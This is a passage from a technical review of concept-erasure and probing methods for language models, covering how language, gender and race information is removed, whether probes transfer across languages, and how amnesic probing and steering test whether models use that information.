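The main test used short biographies, with the person's profession as the task and gender as the unwanted label. Attackers could initially read gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy, about as easily as they can usually read language. Obliviator brought their accuracy close to 53.7%, the score from always guessing "male". This took 483 seconds on one graphics card, including 324 to lower accuracy from 60% to chance. With a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, it took 73 minutes, nearly all of it spent lowering accuracy from 63%.

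Erasing race did much more damage when race and sentiment were correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English, and set the share among sad tweets so that the two shares added up to 100%. They then erased race, without using sentiment labels, until an attacker predicted it correctly 55% of the time.

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
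|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The method lost less than one point without a correlation, but almost 15 points at 80%. Any method would lose some of those points, as in the 80/20 example.

### The conditional autoencoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, by Idan Simai, Shauli Ravfogel and Uri Shaham, uses HSIC only for removal. To preserve everything else, it trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. An encoder e turns h into a code z of 512 numbers. A decoder d receives z together with the unwanted label, and tries to reconstruct h. With language as the label L, the loss would be

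|h − d(z, L)|² + λ · HSIC(z, L)

The decoder already receives the language, so the code doesn't have to contain it. The reconstruction term keeps everything else in the code, and the HSIC term pushes language out. Both networks minimise the same loss, so the training isn't adversarial.

If z is independent of the language, then

I(h; z) = H(h|L) − H(h|z, L)

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. The code then retains H(h|L), the most information about h it can keep when language is completely erased. The theorem describes this ideal outcome and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

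Even the ideal outcome may not keep the code useful for a particular task. The code could still pair English insults with Spanish greetings, as in the earlier toy table, because the decoder is given the language and can undo the swap. A toxicity classifier using the code alone could not then tell the insults from the greetings. The paper rules out such swaps for a related result, about converting vectors from one label to another, by assuming that no two kinds of content are interchangeable in this way.

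On the biographies, the autoencoder kept more information about professions than Obliviator did at similar levels of gender leakage. Neither method used profession labels for the results in this table.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | About 56% | About 74% | About 56% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | About 57% | 76% | About 50% or more |
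| Llama-3.2-1B | About 63% | About 81% | About 66% or more |

Giving Obliviator the profession labels raised its score on BERT to only 61%. But these figures come from the best of five runs for each method, and the 63% on Llama is still well above the 53.7% you would get by always guessing "male".

The theory also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the unwanted label. For language, this is roughly true of parallel translations but not of ordinary comments, where topics and toxicity differ between languages. Simai and colleagues simulated violations of this assumption with artificial vectors built from three content numbers and a label with four values. They increased the label's dependence on one of the numbers until that number determined it completely. An attacker trying to recover the label stayed near chance throughout, and the two unrelated numbers remained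 almost perfectly readable. The code kept most of the information about the related number at moderate levels of dependence, but gradually lost it as the dependence grew. A good method should behave this way, but three numbers are much simpler than the content of a sentence.

Putting reconstructed vectors back into a language model can severely damage its predictions. In a toxicity experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the model's final-layer vectors with the decoder's output raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. Reconstructing the vectors without changing the label did similar damage, so the cause was detail lost in reconstruction, not the removal of toxicity. The paper solved this for steering by adding only the difference between two reconstructions to the original vector. This doesn't work as erasure because the result still contains the original vector.

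### Choosing a method

These papers report no results on erasing language for either of the non-linear methods. The closest evidence is their success with one pair of dialects, African-American and Standard American English. The attempt to remove non-linear traces of language from the vision-language encoders was inconclusive.

For the toxicity project, LEACE is the best starting point if the toxicity probe is linear. It is quick to fit and doesn't need language labels for new comments. The comments used to fit it should have the same share of toxic texts in both languages, since otherwise LEACE will also remove some information about toxicity. If the toxicity classifier is a deep network, the conditional autoencoder is more promising, but someone would first have to test how well it removes language against strong attackers.

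| Method | Guarantee | Language needed at use? | Effect on the model | Stability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | None in practice | No | Retrains the encoder or adds an adapter | Can circle or break down; sensitive to λ | A training run |
| Centering | No linear leakage on the data used for the averages | Yes | None; shifts the vectors | No training | One average per language |
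| Null-space projection | Only that the last probe failed | No | None; may delete many directions | Depends on the number of rounds | One probe per round |
| R-LACE | Only if the game reaches its optimum | No | None; deletes a fixed number of directions | Adversarial, but with a simpler game | Repeated linear training |
| LEACE | No linear leakage on the fitting data, with the smallest affine change | No | None; removes at most K − 1 dimensions | Exact formula | One pass to compute covariances |
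| Obliviator | Independence if HSIC reaches zero, which training may not achieve | No | None; produces vectors the original model can't use | Similar results across a range of settings | 7 to 98 minutes in the reported tests |
| Conditional autoencoder | Maximum retention if reconstruction and independence are perfect | Only for decoding | None; produces codes the original model can't use | One loss, no adversary | 9 to 21 minutes for 500 epochs on the biographies |

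## What does a task probe show if it still works after language is removed?

If a toxicity probe still works after language identity is removed, the model's activations contain information about toxicity that can be extracted in a form that doesn't reveal the language. This doesn't establish that the model itself represents toxicity the same way in every language, because the layers trained to remove language identity may have created the common form.

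### The frozen-model design

A frozen model turns each comment into a vector h, such as the average of its token vectors at one layer. An adapter with, say, two layers turns h into a new vector z. A task head for toxicity and a reversed language head both take z as input. This use of the method needs toxicity labels in both languages. Toxic comments should also be equally common in both, so that removing language doesn't also remove toxicity. After training, the researchers replace the two heads with attackers and a new toxicity probe.

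No published study appears to have trained an adapter with a gradient-reversal language head on a frozen large language model, though Menta's speech adapter is similar. *Cross-Language Speaker Attribute Prediction Using MIL and RL* (Shu, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) is the closest work on text. Shu and colleagues predicted the gender and age of 527 Twitter users across five languages. They ran the tweets through a frozen encoder, trained a small network on the resulting vectors, and attached a gradient-reversal language head to that network. They report that adding the head raised macro F1 for gender in eight of nine settings, and they infer that the network had learned language-invariant features.

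The scores don't justify that inference. The largest gain, from 0.373 to 0.542, came with XLM-RoBERTa as the encoder. If about 60% of users have the same gender, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores about 0.37. The same 0.373 recurs in several settings, so the system without the head had probably learned nothing. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5. RoBERTa, an English-only encoder, gained up to 0.137, so this kind of improvement evidently doesn't require a multilingual encoder with concepts shared across languages.

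### Four possible outcomes

In the table, accuracy "holds" if it is about as high as with the same adapter trained at λ = 0.

| Toxicity accuracy | Attackers looking for language | Explanations that remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Fail | The model has a shared representation of toxicity; the adapter built one; another confound predicts toxicity in both languages; the attackers missed something |
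| Holds | Succeed | The reversal changed little; the probe ignores the remaining language information; the probe uses it |
| Falls | Fail | The probe had needed language; information about toxicity disappeared along with language; adversarial training disrupted the task |
| Falls | Succeed | The adapter lost information about toxicity but kept language; training broke down |

Even without scrubbing, an ordinary probe that scores 85% when half the comments in each language are toxic must be using something besides language. If accuracy holds after scrubbing and the attackers fail, the only new finding is that toxicity remains readable from a vector that hides the language. This does not show that the model has a language-independent concept of toxicity, because the adapter had full access to the language when it produced that vector.

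A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret if the researchers also measure a task that should not depend on language, such as telling long comments from short ones. If accuracy falls 15 points on both tasks, gradient reversal has probably damaged the representation in general.

### When the adapter creates the shared concept

An adapter has enough weights to learn a great deal from the toxicity labels. If a model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, a linear probe has about 2,000 weights, while an adapter with a hidden layer of 512 units has about 2.1 million. The adapter could learn from the labels that "idiot" and "idiota" are both insults, even if nothing in the model connects the two words.

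The adapter can also merge two separate codes. In this example, the first number in h represents toxicity in English only, the second toxicity in Spanish only, and the third the language. The adapter adds the first two numbers and drops the third.

| Text | h | z |
|---|---|---|
| English insult | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| English greeting | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Spanish insult | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Spanish greeting | (0, −1, −1) | −1 |

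A toxicity probe on z is always right, and no attacker can identify the language from z with more than 50% accuracy. These are the best possible results, yet the model has no shared code for toxicity. A linear probe trained on the English activations would use only their first number, so it would give every Spanish comment a score of 0 and do no better than guessing.

A non-linear adapter can even merge codes when two languages encode the same property in opposite ways. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 for toxic English and harmless Spanish comments and −1 for harmless English and toxic Spanish ones, and a second number is +1 for English and −1 for Spanish. Multiplying them gives +1 for every toxic comment and −1 for every harmless one. The adapter has to use the language to compute toxicity, but its output contains no information about language.

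This is normal behaviour for an adapter. The task loss trains it to give toxic comments in both languages similar vectors, and the reversed gradient trains it to remove whatever still distinguishes the languages.

### Confounds that both languages share

The reversed head removes only information that helps it tell languages apart. If toxic comments in both languages are mostly about politics, a probe that detects politics will work equally well in English and Spanish, and the reversal doesn't push the model to remove the political signal. Similarly, if a project has too few toxic comments and translates extra ones into both languages, its probe may learn to detect translated text instead of toxicity.

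*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) shows how to test for such a confound. Language models usually assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, so a grammaticality probe might only be detecting probable sentences. The test was to retrain the probes on data with the opposite correlation, using ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20% and grammatical ones from the least probable 20%. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points across 25 models, so the probes were not mainly detecting probability.

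For toxicity, one could train the probe on toxic comments about football and harmless comments about politics, then test it on ordinary comments. If it had only learned to recognise politics, it would do worse than chance. This test works only for confounds that someone has thought of. The grammaticality probes also succeeded on 11% of tests where the sentences differed in something other than grammar, such as plausibility, compared with 56% of grammar tests.

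### Controls for the adapter

The most basic control is the same adapter trained with λ = 0. If attackers fail on its output too, something other than the reversal hid the language. If toxicity accuracy is the same with and without reversal, hiding the language didn't reduce it. But in the example with two separate codes, an adapter trained with λ = 0 would also learn to add the first two numbers, so this control can't reveal merging.

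A reversed head trained on shuffled language labels shows how much adversarial training lowers task accuracy by itself. If toxicity accuracy falls by ten points with the real labels and by eight with the shuffled ones, most of the loss is unrelated to language. The shuffled head can understate this harm, because it learns little that is consistent from random labels and usually sends back a weaker gradient. Raising λ for the shuffled head until the two gradients are about equally large makes the comparison fairer.

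Researchers can find out how much the adapter learned from the labels by repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of the model, where an adapter can still memorise insults in both languages. If toxicity accuracy is 80% with the untrained model and 85% with the trained one, the model's training contributed little. Comparing the two after both a few hundred and many thousands of labelled comments also helps, because an adapter should quickly learn a concept that already exists in the model.

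Languages kept out of all training are a much better test for merging. Suppose the adapter, both heads and the toxicity probe were trained only on English and Spanish. If French toxicity has its own number in h, the adapter has never learned to use it, and the probe will be at chance in French. Good accuracy in French is therefore evidence that the model had something in common across languages before the adapter was added. French must also not be used to choose the layer or λ. Because French is close to Spanish, a more distant language such as Turkish is a stricter test.

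Results on the training languages are a poor guide to this test. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* reports an equal error rate of 2.96% on the training languages for a system with a reversed head and 3.06% for one without. On 38 new languages, the system with the reversed head did worse, at 5.02% compared with 4.34%. The paper attributes the worse result to the choice of fine-tuning data, which also differed between the two systems, so the reversed head may not be the cause. Both systems also trained the underlying speech model rather than freezing it.

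In the last control, researchers omit the adapter and train a plain linear probe on the frozen model's activations in one language, then test it in others. Because the probe gets no labels from the test language, it cannot learn to merge the two languages' codes.

### How well do probes transfer between languages?

Some linear probes perform almost as well in a new language. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B to detect when an AI agent had come across malicious instructions planted in its material. A probe trained on English had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese, and one trained on Chinese had an AUROC of 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English. In a student project, Wiryadi (2026) took a probe that detects high-stakes conversations and translated its tests into Indonesian, a language absent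 from the probe's training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896.

Grammar transfers less well. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on ordinary English sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested it on human-made collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in six other languages. The table shows AUROC scores for Gemma-2-9B. The second row uses the model's probability for each sentence instead of a probe.

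| | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-trained probe | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sentence probability | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The English-trained probe outperformed sentence probability in every language, so it had probably learned something about grammar that English shares with Japanese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because English dominates the models' training text.

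The best evidence on toxicity comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which used sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's activations as tens of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* selected up to ten features per layer that were active more often in toxic English comments than in harmless ones, and labelled a comment toxic if any of these features was active at any token. This rule had an F1 score above 0.90 in English. The same features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic.

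The features were selected using only English labels, so merging can't explain the success in Russian. Half the test comments were toxic, so labelling every comment toxic would give an F1 of 0.67, and the weaker results should be judged against that figure. Features selected separately in each of 13 languages overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages. For these models, the evidence favours partly shared features for toxicity over a single concept for all languages.

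### English safety probes in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found almost no transfer. They gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters harmful and safe prompts in English, Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. For each language they computed d, the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for safe ones, at the last token of the prompt. They then measured how much of the English difference reappears in another language:

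retained = 100 · (d<sub>English</sub> · d<sub>other</sub>) / (d<sub>English</sub> · d<sub>English</sub>)

The result is 100% if the two differences are identical and 0% in the example with separate codes for English and Spanish toxicity. The table shows their results at layer 16 for direct translations of the harmful prompts.

| | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
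| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture gave similar figures. Only Swahili in Llama retained a substantial share, and this figure understates how well the Swahili and English directions agree. Their cosine similarity was 0.46, but the share also depends on length, and the Swahili difference was only about 60% as long as the English one.

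Results were less consistent for a linear probe trained on the English prompts. In Mistral, it assigned fairly high probabilities of harm to harmful Swahili prompts, although the Swahili and English differences pointed in slightly opposite directions. These probabilities are informative only if safe Swahili prompts get lower ones, because a probe that scored all Swahili text as harmful would score harmful prompts high too.

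Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful meaning in these languages but don't connect it to their safety mechanisms. Their evidence that the models encode this meaning is weak. Translated and culturally adapted prompts gave nearly the same difference vector, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, but both calculations subtract the same average of safe prompts, so anything unusual about the safe prompts makes the two results more alike. The models' tokenizers also break Amharic into small fragments. Native speakers judged the models' understanding of Twi and Amharic to be mostly weak, and a model that hardly understands a prompt has no harmful meaning to represent.

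A comparison with a probe trained on Twi itself is missing. If that probe worked where the English probe failed, the model would have a separate representation of harm in Twi. If both failed, the model would probably not represent harm in Twi, at least not linearly.

### Different codes or only a different offset?

Ramos Fernandez made this comparison for natural language inference. In the last layer of Olmo 3 7B, a model trained almost entirely on English, a probe trained on Japanese had a macro F1 of 0.82, the same as a probe trained on Dutch, so the model did represent the answer for Japanese text. But probes trained on English, Spanish or Dutch did badly on Japanese at every depth, while probes trained on Japanese worked well on the other three languages in the middle layers.

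Some of these failures were easy to repair. After two more passes through the new language's training data, scores rose considerably, and some probes did as well in a second European language as in their first. Scores in Japanese improved too, but it remained the hardest language to transfer to. The cosine similarity between a probe's old and new weights never fell below 0.998.

A simple shift could explain why such small changes help. Suppose an English probe scores insults at 3 and greetings at 1, with a threshold of 2. If every Spanish score is 3 lower, insults score 0 and greetings score −2, so the probe classifies every Spanish comment as harmless. With equal numbers of insults and greetings, its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1 because every insult still ranks above every greeting. Low accuracy with a high AUROC therefore suggests a shared code with a different offset. Centering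 would correct the offset if toxic comments are equally common in both languages.

In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that frozen language models produced misaligned embeddings for sentences with the same meaning in different languages. They estimated the language-specific part of the embeddings from parallel sentences and removed it without any training, which improved the embeddings both within and across languages. At least some of the mismatch between languages is therefore easy to separate from meaning. The representations may differ more deeply for languages with little training text, since Li and colleagues found that the directions their probes used were less similar for these languages.

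### Is language separate from other concepts?

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, measured how far the directions for different languages overlap with each other and with other concepts. They studied Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages and three concepts unrelated to language, including male versus female. For each pair, they took words and their translations and averaged the differences between their unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score possible next tokens. They measured the overlap between two such directions u and v as

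u<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> v

where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance stops directions from seeming related only because the vocabulary varies a lot along both. A value near zero means that the directions are separate.

In Qwen3-4B, most pairs of language directions with no language in common barely overlapped. The overlap that remained depended on how similar the languages were. For example, French and Spanish text differed along the direction from Italian to Portuguese, but hardly at all along the direction from male to female. Removing the difference between French and Spanish could therefore also affect Italian and Portuguese, but would probably do little harm to a concept like gender.

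Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can have little overlap by chance, so the pattern of overlaps is better evidence than their low values. They also examined only the embedding and unembedding spaces, whereas toxicity features overlapped most in the middle layers.

Even perfect separation between language and toxicity would not make toxicity a shared concept. In the merging adapter example, the number for language is completely separate from both numbers for toxicity, but toxicity is still coded differently in English and Spanish.

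## Does the model itself use the language information?

Current multilingual models use language information, at least to choose which language to write in. Deleting or shifting that information while a model is running changes the words it produces. It is much less clear whether the same information affects other outputs, such as a label marking a comment as toxic or not. Neither a probe nor a reversed language head can answer that question for an existing model.

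### Present, readable and used

Three claims about a representation are easy to confuse:

- Language is present if some function, however complicated, could predict it from the vectors.
- Language is readable by a given kind of classifier if such a classifier, once trained, predicts it on new text better than chance.
- A model uses language if its output changes when someone alters only the language information in the vectors.

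Suppose a vector has two numbers: t, which is +1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, and l, which is +1 for English and −1 for Spanish. One model computes its toxicity score as t, and another computes it as t + 0.5l. The first gives every toxic comment a score of 1, while the second gives toxic comments 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Spanish. A linear probe identifies the language perfectly in both models, but because their vectors are identical, no probe trained on the vectors can show which model uses the language.

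A model can also use information that a linear probe can't read, such as the product of two numbers, which later layers could compute.

### Why a reversed head cannot settle the question

Suppose researchers retrain the second model with a reversed language head. The new encoder drops l, the new task head uses t alone, and toxicity accuracy stays high. This shows that the task is possible without language information, but the original model still adds 0.5l to every score. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) rejected gradient reversal in *Amnesic Probing* because it changes the encoder whose behaviour they wanted to explain. Training an adapter on a frozen model doesn't solve this problem, because the model's own output never passes through the adapter.

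Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) state in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that if a model keeps its accuracy when adversarial training actually suppresses a property, the task doesn't require that property.

### Properties that a model stores but does not need

Ravichander and colleagues also showed that a model can store a property that is useless for its task. They trained four small encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Probes of these encoders still identified the tense of other sentences correctly 78–83% of the time (chance was 50%), compared with 80–83% for encoders trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses.

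Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With randomly initialized word vectors, the probes scored only 61–63%, but whether tense had varied in the training data again made almost no difference.

In Tanti and colleagues' experiment, language also remained easy to identify in Wikipedia paragraphs after ordinary fine-tuning on natural language inference. Language could not help with the task, because all the task labels were for English text.

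In another test, Ravichander and colleagues used strings of the letters a, b and c. The task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Every string began with a or b, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of them, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. An attacker could still tell from the encoder's vectors whether a string contained a c, with 90.3% accuracy.

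They then added a gradient-reversal head to remove this information and tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 5. The head's accuracy was below 50% every time, but new attackers scored between 94.5% and 100%, higher than without the head. Accuracy on the main task stayed at essentially 100%. Reversal worked better when c was related to something else in the data, such as the first letter, but at best it lowered the attacker's accuracy from 93.6% to 62.3%.

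### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues test for use by erasing a property inside the running model. Their method, amnesic probing, has three steps:

1. Erase the property from the model's vectors at one layer by null-space projection.
2. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model, whose weights stay the same, and measure how its output changes.
3. Repeat the experiment, deleting an equal number of random directions instead.

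They applied this to the last layer of the original English BERT and measured how often the model predicted the right word. Without any deletion, it was right about 94% of the time, which is high because the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word prediction after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
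| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase more reliably than it could identify grammatical roles. Yet erasing phrase boundaries didn't harm word prediction, so the last step of prediction apparently doesn't use them. BERT may still use them in some cases. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase boundaries lowered performance by up to 1.5 points, and the boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

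### What the random control leaves open

The random control tests whether deleting that many directions would damage any model output, regardless of what they contain. For grammatical roles, deleting random directions produces most of the same collapse.

However, random directions are a lenient comparison. On average, 36 random directions out of 768 account for about 5% of the variation between vectors, while the directions a probe finds may account for much more. A stricter control uses random directions along which the vectors vary about as much as they do along the probe's directions.

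Neither control accounts for correlated features. Suppose the Spanish comments are mostly about football, and the model's toxicity verdict depends on topic but not on language. Erasing language would also erase some information about football. The verdicts would change, but they would not change under random deletion, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses language. This can happen because, as Kumar and colleagues showed, a probe may use correlated features even when they aren't necessary.

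Elazar and colleagues have a second control for this. They add the true label back to the erased vector and retrain the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of the label can account for the damage. Word prediction recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing the roles had destroyed other information too. Recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding the labels to intact vectors also raised accuracy by 3–4 points. The control would fail in the football example, because the label "Spanish" predicts the topic, and restoring it would also restore much of the lost information about football.

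A more precise erasure method reduces the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any deletion.

| Property | Null-space projection | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
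| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Null-space projection did less damage than random deletion for two of the three properties, which is unsurprising because it had used more than 760 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. LEACE needed at most 45 and always did more damage than random deletion. BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but much less than the original experiment suggested. After either method erased the 12 parts of speech, a new probe was about as accurate as always guessing the most common one, yet null-space projection lowered word-prediction scores by 21 points and LEACE by only 4. Most of the larger drop probably came from losing other information, though some may reflect non-linear traces of the part of speech.

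### Deleting one direction is not erasure

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting only the single direction a probe uses can't establish whether the model needed a property, because the property is usually still there afterward. Many researchers take this shortcut and conclude that the model needed the property if its accuracy falls, and ignored it if accuracy doesn't fall.

In Jiang's example, y is +1 for English and −1 for Spanish, and the model stores it twice, as h = (y, y). If a probe uses the first number, deleting that direction gives h′ = (0, y).

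| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Always right | At chance |
| Probe refitted on the new vectors | Always right | Always right |
| Model that reads the first number | Works | Fails |
| Model that reads the second number | Works | Works |

Both models use the language, and the deletion removes it from neither vector. The experiment shows only which copy each model reads.

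Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on formal tasks, not on language identity. One task, parity, was to classify the number of ones so far as odd or even after each digit of a binary string. Another was to track how deeply brackets were nested. In one parity network, a probe scored 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% when refitted afterwards. In a network trained on brackets, the refitted probe stayed at 100%, even though the deletion had reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third.

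Jiang then used null-space projection, with a limit on the number of deletions. The effect on two pretrained models was large. Jiang measured it as the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity, the deletion removed 0.71 of the above-chance accuracy of Pythia-160M, an ordinary small language model, and 0.89 of that of Mamba-130M, which has a different design. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 0.03. Chance on parity is 50%, so a model that started at 100% would fall to 64.5% with the first loss and 55.5% with the second.

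These figures are averages over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. The erasure was incomplete, since only 4 of 16 runs across both models and tasks reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Jiang therefore treats the losses as a minimum for the loss under full erasure. That reading assumes that the deleted directions contained nothing else the model needed, which the random control can't establish. On brackets, the contrast was much weaker, and Pythia lost 0.42 from random deletion alone.

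In one small network, by contrast, after Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe was almost at chance on parity, but the network's accuracy didn't fall. Linear erasure can evidently miss what a network uses.

Models probably store language identity redundantly too, since null-space projection failed to remove it from the vision-language encoders discussed earlier. Finding no effect after deleting one "language direction" is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use language identity.

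### Pushing a representation towards another language

Researchers can also replace language information rather than erase it, for example by making the vector for an English sentence look Spanish. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The study used separate probes to measure completeness, meaning how fully the intervention achieved its aim, and selectivity, meaning how little it affected another property. A perfect score on either measure is 1. Null-space projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers to push vectors to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

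Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores poorly because every English subject is either singular or plural, so an erased vector corresponds to no real sentence. Erasing language has the same problem, since every text is in some language. But their probes were trained only on unaltered vectors, and a probe can produce confident, meaningless outputs for a vector unlike those in its training data. This may partly explain erasure's low score.

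In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) applied AlterRep to language identity. They trained linear classifiers on the last layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa to distinguish English from Spanish, Finnish, Hindi or Korean. AlterRep keeps the part of a vector that the classifiers don't use, makes all the remaining components point towards a chosen language, and multiplies them by a constant, here 3. For example, if the chosen language is Spanish, a component of 0.5 towards English becomes 1.5 towards Spanish.

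Srinivasan and colleagues then had the models fill a gap in a sentence. When they shifted the representation of an English sentence towards Spanish, English words became less likely and Spanish words more likely, while the probability of words from a third language changed little. The models' output therefore depends on the language information that the classifiers found.

The push did not produce translations. If the missing word was "cherry", the Spanish "cereza" gained no more than an unrelated word such as "lápiz" (pencil). Translations and random words both became more likely 98% of the time in multilingual BERT and 92% of the time in XLM-RoBERTa. For the sentence "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a …", the model's top guesses had included "friend", "house" and "dream". After the push, they included the common Spanish words "la", "del" and "más".

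A second experiment used factual questions in English, Hindi and Korean. In XLM-RoBERTa, the correct answer in the new language rose 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a random word, so the push may have preserved a little meaning there.

The lack of translations is weak evidence about how the models handle meaning in earlier layers, because at the last layer they have almost nothing left to do but choose a word. The choice of directions may also affect whether translations appear. Srinivasan and colleagues note that *It's not Greek to mBERT* did obtain translations from multilingual BERT by subtracting one language's average vector and adding another's.

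### Steering larger models

Srivastav tested larger and newer models, seven in all, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, the method finds the main direction of variation that best separates two languages, using the last tokens of parallel sentences. It then adds a multiple of that direction while the model is writing:

h′ = h + α · Δ · d

Here d is the direction, Δ is the average distance between the languages along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. With α = 1, the average English vector moves to the average Chinese vector's position along d.

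At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts towards Chinese with α = 5 made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. In the other direction, steering reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. Setting α = 5 pushes the vectors five times the normal distance between languages, well outside their usual range, but at layer 20, α = 1 was enough to switch completely from Spanish to Chinese.

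Identifying the language with a probe is far easier than controlling it by steering. Probes can identify the language at almost every layer of current models, but steering this model from English to Chinese worked well only in layers 17–23. Steering from English to Spanish worked best in layers 5–7 and 17–21. The best layers also differed between models. In all eight comparisons that involved English, steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it.

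Deleting the direction had a different effect from pushing along it. With Chinese prompts, deletion in the early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%. Deletion at layer 24, the last layer, reduced it to 17.6%. The early layers may hold other copies of the language information, as in Jiang's example, or later layers may recompute it. Finding out would require refitting a probe after the deletion. Srivastav doesn't claim that the direction is strictly necessary, and suggests that the model falls back on English without it.

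In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found signs of such redundancy in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active mainly in one language, then deleted the top two for that language. Predictions got much worse in that language but changed little in others, so the deletions did not damage the model generally. In some layers, deleting both French features worsened French predictions by more than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, as one would expect if each feature can partly substitute for the other.

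A model's default language can also hide its use of language information. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models trained on a great deal of French. They located attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, that carry the output language. Switching off the most important ones made the models clearly worse at predicting German text. In the two larger models, it had no significant effect on French, and they suggest that French is these models' default. Similarly, if a model defaults to English, erasing language information from English prompts might change nothing even if the model normally uses that information, so the experiment has to include other languages.

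### Which outputs depend on language?

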